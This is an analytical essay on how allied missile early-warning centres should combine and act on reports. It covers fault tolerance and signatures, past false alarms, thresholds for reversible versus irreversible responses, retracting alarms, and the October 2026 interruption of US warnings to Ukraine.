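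The chip that failed in June 1980 was a faulty member of this kind, because it made the multiplexer send different missile counts to different command posts. Officers found the fault by comparing their displays, as the method requires.

With digital signatures, three nations are enough to cope with one faulty member. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, so C can no longer invent a message from A. If A signs "launch" for B and "no launch" for C, B and C can compare the signed messages and prove that A is faulty. They can then follow a rule they agreed beforehand, such as ignoring A. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that signed messages let honest members agree however many others are faulty.

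Allied reports can agree and still be false. An honest ally can sign a false alarm, and the signature shows only who sent it. The 3f + 1 rule also assumes that no more than f members are faulty at once, but a shared cause can easily make more than f fail together. Suppose four nations each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours. If their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong in the same hour about four times in a billion hours. If a shared cause sets off all four in a tenth of those alarms (β = 0.1), they will unanimously confirm a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or 25,000 times as often.

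Voting can also reject a correct report. If only South Korea's radar covers the early part of a flight, the United States and Japan might outvote South Korea even though their sensors could not have detected the missile. Signatures and the four-nation rule help ensure that every ally has the same set of reports, but what those reports prove still depends on their physical sources.

### Three rules replayed

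The table compares three simple rules for responding to the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. To show the downside of waiting, it also includes a hypothetical attack by a short-range missile with a five-minute flight. In that attack, a satellite report arrives one minute after launch, staff need another 30 seconds to compare displays, and radar confirms the missile after three minutes.

| Event | Act on any alarm | Follow most displays | Require two independent physical sources |
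|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test data | False response | False response, because all four American posts showed the attack | No response, because satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 3 June 1980, faulty chip | False response | No response, because accounts describe false counts at only two of the four posts | No response, because no sensor reported an attack |
| September 1983, sunlight | False response | False response, because the alarm passed up the chain automatically | No response, because only the satellites reported launches |
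| Real short-range attack | Warning after 1 minute, 4 minutes left | Warning after 1.5 minutes, 3.5 left | Warning after 3 minutes, 2 left |
| Total cost | 3 false responses, no delay | 2 false responses, half a minute lost | No false responses, 2 minutes lost |

Acting on what most displays show is a poor compromise. It would have prevented the June 1980 response only by luck, and it fails whenever the displays depend on one source. It would also have delayed the warning of a real attack.

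Requiring two sources appears to prevent the most false alarms partly because of which incidents were chosen. The rule would not have dismissed the Soviet exercise launch of March 1980, because satellites and radars both correctly detect a real rocket. It also delays the warning by two minutes, which would be too late for many people if they needed two and a half minutes to reach shelter. For an intercontinental missile, the wait for radar is longer but still leaves time to protect people and aircraft.

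Acting on any alarm is tolerable only if the alarms have already been screened. If a city sounded its sirens for every false alarm that US staff dismiss, residents would soon ignore the sirens.

### Speed first or certainty first

Commanders who protect troops and cities from short-range missiles generally prefer speed. American regional commanders chose assured warning for this reason, and Japan's defence minister defended the Hokkaido alert of 2023 although the missile never came near the island. They argue that a false alert takes up a few minutes of people's time, while a late one may lead to deaths.

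A rough calculation supports sounding a siren on a single report in some conditions. Suppose a siren sends three million people to shelter for 15 minutes, taking up 750,000 hours of their time. If a timely warning of a conventional strike saves ten people who would each live another 40 years, it saves about 3.5 million hours. The siren is then worth sounding when the chance of an attack is above about 21%. In the wartime hour, a single report meets that threshold with t at 0.9 but not with t at 0.5. For a nuclear strike, where a warning might save 10,000 lives, the threshold drops to about 0.02%, so one fully trusted alarm would justify a siren even in a quiet hour.

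Those who put certainty first object that false alerts do harm this calculation leaves out, because people stop responding to alerts. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. Missile alerts differ from tornado warnings, and other differences between areas might explain some of the effect, but it is large enough to count against a policy of alerting on every report.

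Their stronger argument is about irreversible responses. The Soviet General Staff, according to Podvig, expected to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, and American strategic warning must be unambiguous. A government that launched on a 90% chance of attack would start a nuclear war by mistake one time in ten, a risk that no likely gain in speed could justify.

Much of this dispute disappears once each side specifies the response it has in mind. A centre can take protective, reversible steps quickly on weak evidence, and demand much stronger evidence for anything else.

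| Response | Can staff undo it? | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Call in staff, turn a radar, phone the ally | Within seconds | Any report, even an unverified one |
| Sound sirens and stop trains | Within minutes, at some cost in public trust | One report that passes the message checks, if the danger is high enough |
| Start bomber engines or send up a command aircraft | Within an hour, but a rival may see it and react | Sensor data that staff have checked directly |
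| Fire at an aircraft | No | Two independent sources, one of them on the aircraft's identity |
| Launch nuclear weapons | No | Two physical sources at the very least, and preferably confirmed explosions |

It matters how visible a response is, as well as whether it can be reversed. A rival can notice sirens as easily as bomber engines, but sirens are a much weaker sign of an attack because they protect civilians.

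The compromise has weaknesses. One reversible step can set off others, as in June 1980, when a conference meant to end the alarm led to a command aircraft taking off. Staff who have already taken several steps may also find it harder to believe that the alarm is false. And a missile-defence crew with one minute left cannot wait for a second source before firing. Shooting at an incoming missile is far less dangerous than shooting at an aircraft if the crew can reliably tell them apart, but Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 because their software could not distinguish them from missiles.

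### Withdrawing a false alarm

A false alarm keeps causing harm until everyone who received it knows it was false. On 13 January 2018, a state emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the islands. Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, and they posted a correction on Twitter 13 minutes after the warning. But they didn't send a correction to phones until 38 minutes after the warning. The agency had prepared a template for the warning but not for a correction.

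When a fusion centre withdraws an alarm it shared with allies, the withdrawal has to reach everyone who received the alarm. If the centre sent the alarm to Tokyo by data link and Tokyo passed it to local governments by text message, a phone call to one liaison officer will not reach the people who are sheltering. The withdrawal should carry the same number as the alarm, and each recipient should forward it to everyone they sent the alarm to. Allies who based their own assessments on the alarm must withdraw those too, or the old alarm may return as a new report.

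The withdrawal of an alarm needs the same checks as the alarm itself. An attacker who forged a withdrawal might send people out of their shelters just before the missiles arrived, so a centre should require a signature or a call-back and look at its own sensors before it cancels an alert.

### When the reports stop

Ukraine depends on American satellites for early notice of Russian ballistic missiles. On 12 October 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with ballistic missiles, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that partners had given no warning, according to NV's *Allies failed to warn Ukraine of overnight Russian missile strike on Kyiv* (2026). He said the attack involved five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones, according to Murdoch's *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash* (2026). *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine*,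 by the missile analyst Hoffmann (2026), dates the first reports that Washington "may have stopped" sharing the satellite data to the same day.

President Donald Trump denied it by the next day. 24 Канал's *США продолжают предоставлять Украине разведывательные данные по 4 направлениям* (2026) relayed a BBC report that Washington was still providing launch warnings, satellite images and data on targets in Russia. The Ukrainian news agency UNN relayed a different explanation from Politico, whose source said the Americans had blamed bad weather, which officials in Kyiv considered an inadequate reason. Kyiv normally receives the warnings through a system that American forces and NATO members help to run, and UNN noted that the system had failed before.

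On 14 October, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some important intelligence (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). Four days later, Zelensky told NBC that sharing had been interrupted and then "de-blocked", adding, "Now it works" (KSL, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*).

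That night Russia struck Kyiv at 11 p.m. and again at 3 a.m. Yuriy Ihnat, the spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that no allied alert had arrived before the first strike because of "certain technical reasons", but that one had arrived before the second (NV's *Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike* (2026)). On 19 October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said of US intelligence sharing, "There has been no pause" (The New Indian Express' *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026)). He pointed instead to a software problem that had occurred in Ukraine's own warning system a few nights earlier (Katola's *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves* (2026)). The next day Zelensky said that the warnings were arriving again (The Irish Times' *US resumes sharing missile intelligence with Ukraine, says Zelenskiy* (2026)).

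The two governments agree that at least one warning failed to reach Kyiv, since the American explanations would make no sense otherwise. Ukrainian officials say warnings failed to arrive before several strikes. Both governments agree that warnings were working again by 20 October, but they disagree about why the warnings had stopped.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
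|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate American pause | Zelensky | Washington had cut off intelligence in March 2025, and relations were again poor | Trump and Rubio deny it, and another warning failed after Zelensky said the pause was over |
| Bad weather | American officials, according to Politico's source | Cloud can hide the exhaust of a short-range missile | It would have to explain failures on several nights |
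| A software or technical fault | Rubio, and Ihnat for the 11 p.m. strike | Warnings failed and returned within four hours | It does not explain Zelensky's claim that the Americans lifted a block |

The failure at 11 p.m. on 18 October was probably technical. Ihnat had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for Washington, though Kyiv may have wanted to avoid another quarrel. It would also be odd to suspend warnings for one strike and restore them for the next. A deliberate pause earlier that week remains possible but unconfirmed. Zelensky's claim is credible because Washington had already suspended sharing during a diplomatic confrontation, as Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) reports. The length of the gap is also uncertain, since Zelensky described a three-day suspension, while Murdoch's *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*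 (2026) describes a week of attacks on Kyiv without advance notice.

### What silence is worth

An officer in Kyiv could not wait for this dispute to end before deciding what a quiet screen meant. If a feed that detects 95% of attacks is certainly working, its silence cuts the odds of an attack twentyfold. If there is a chance u that the feed is down or the ally is withholding data, the likelihood ratio of silence is about

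u + (1 − u) × 0.05

Silence cuts the odds of a launch only about sevenfold when u is 0.1, and only about halves them when u is 0.5. Once the feed has stopped, silence is no evidence, so it is a mistake to treat "no warning received" as "no launch detected".

Under its rule for crises, NORAD makes the opposite assumption, that an unexplained loss of a sensor may be a sign of attack. The rule is reasonable only if feeds fail more often during attacks than at other times. Suppose a feed fails in one quiet hour in 1,000, but one attack in ten begins by cutting it. Losing the feed is then 100 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet hour. If the ally also suspends the feed for political reasons, so that it is off in one hour in ten whether or not there is an attack, the ratio falls to about 2. An ally that withholds warnings as leverage therefore also deprives the receiver of a possible sign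 of attack. Public arguments about the gap are also dangerous, because an enemy who learns that the warnings have stopped has a reason to strike before they resume.

A regular status message would remove much of the doubt. If the ally's system sent a signed "working, nothing detected" every ten seconds, the receiver would notice a broken link within about half a minute. NORAD's line checks had a similar purpose. To detect an ally that keeps sending status messages but withholds launch reports, the receiver has to compare the feed with launches it knows about from other sources. If the ally's system detects 95% of launches, a working feed would miss two in a row only once in 400 times, so in wartime the receiver could detect withheld reports after very few strikes. In peacetime, it could use announced space launches and missile tests for the comparison.

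The receiver also needs a separate rule for when the feed is off. A strict requirement for two independent sources would silence Kyiv's sirens whenever American data stopped, because Ukraine would have radars but no infrared satellites. At 11 p.m. on 18 October, the air force posted a warning on Telegram using its own information. Ihnat said that Ukraine has its own radars and electronic surveillance for detecting launches.

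Even when the American alert arrives, the air force's central command post verifies it before sirens sound, and Ihnat estimated that about one minute was left in both strikes that night. That suggests the allied warning helped Kyiv little on that occasion, although the two launches may have differed in ways he did not describe. The quickest improvement might be to shorten the checks for sirens, which can be called off, while keeping them for decisions to fire. Replacing the American data would take much longer, and Hoffmann expects Europe will be unable to do so before the 2030s.
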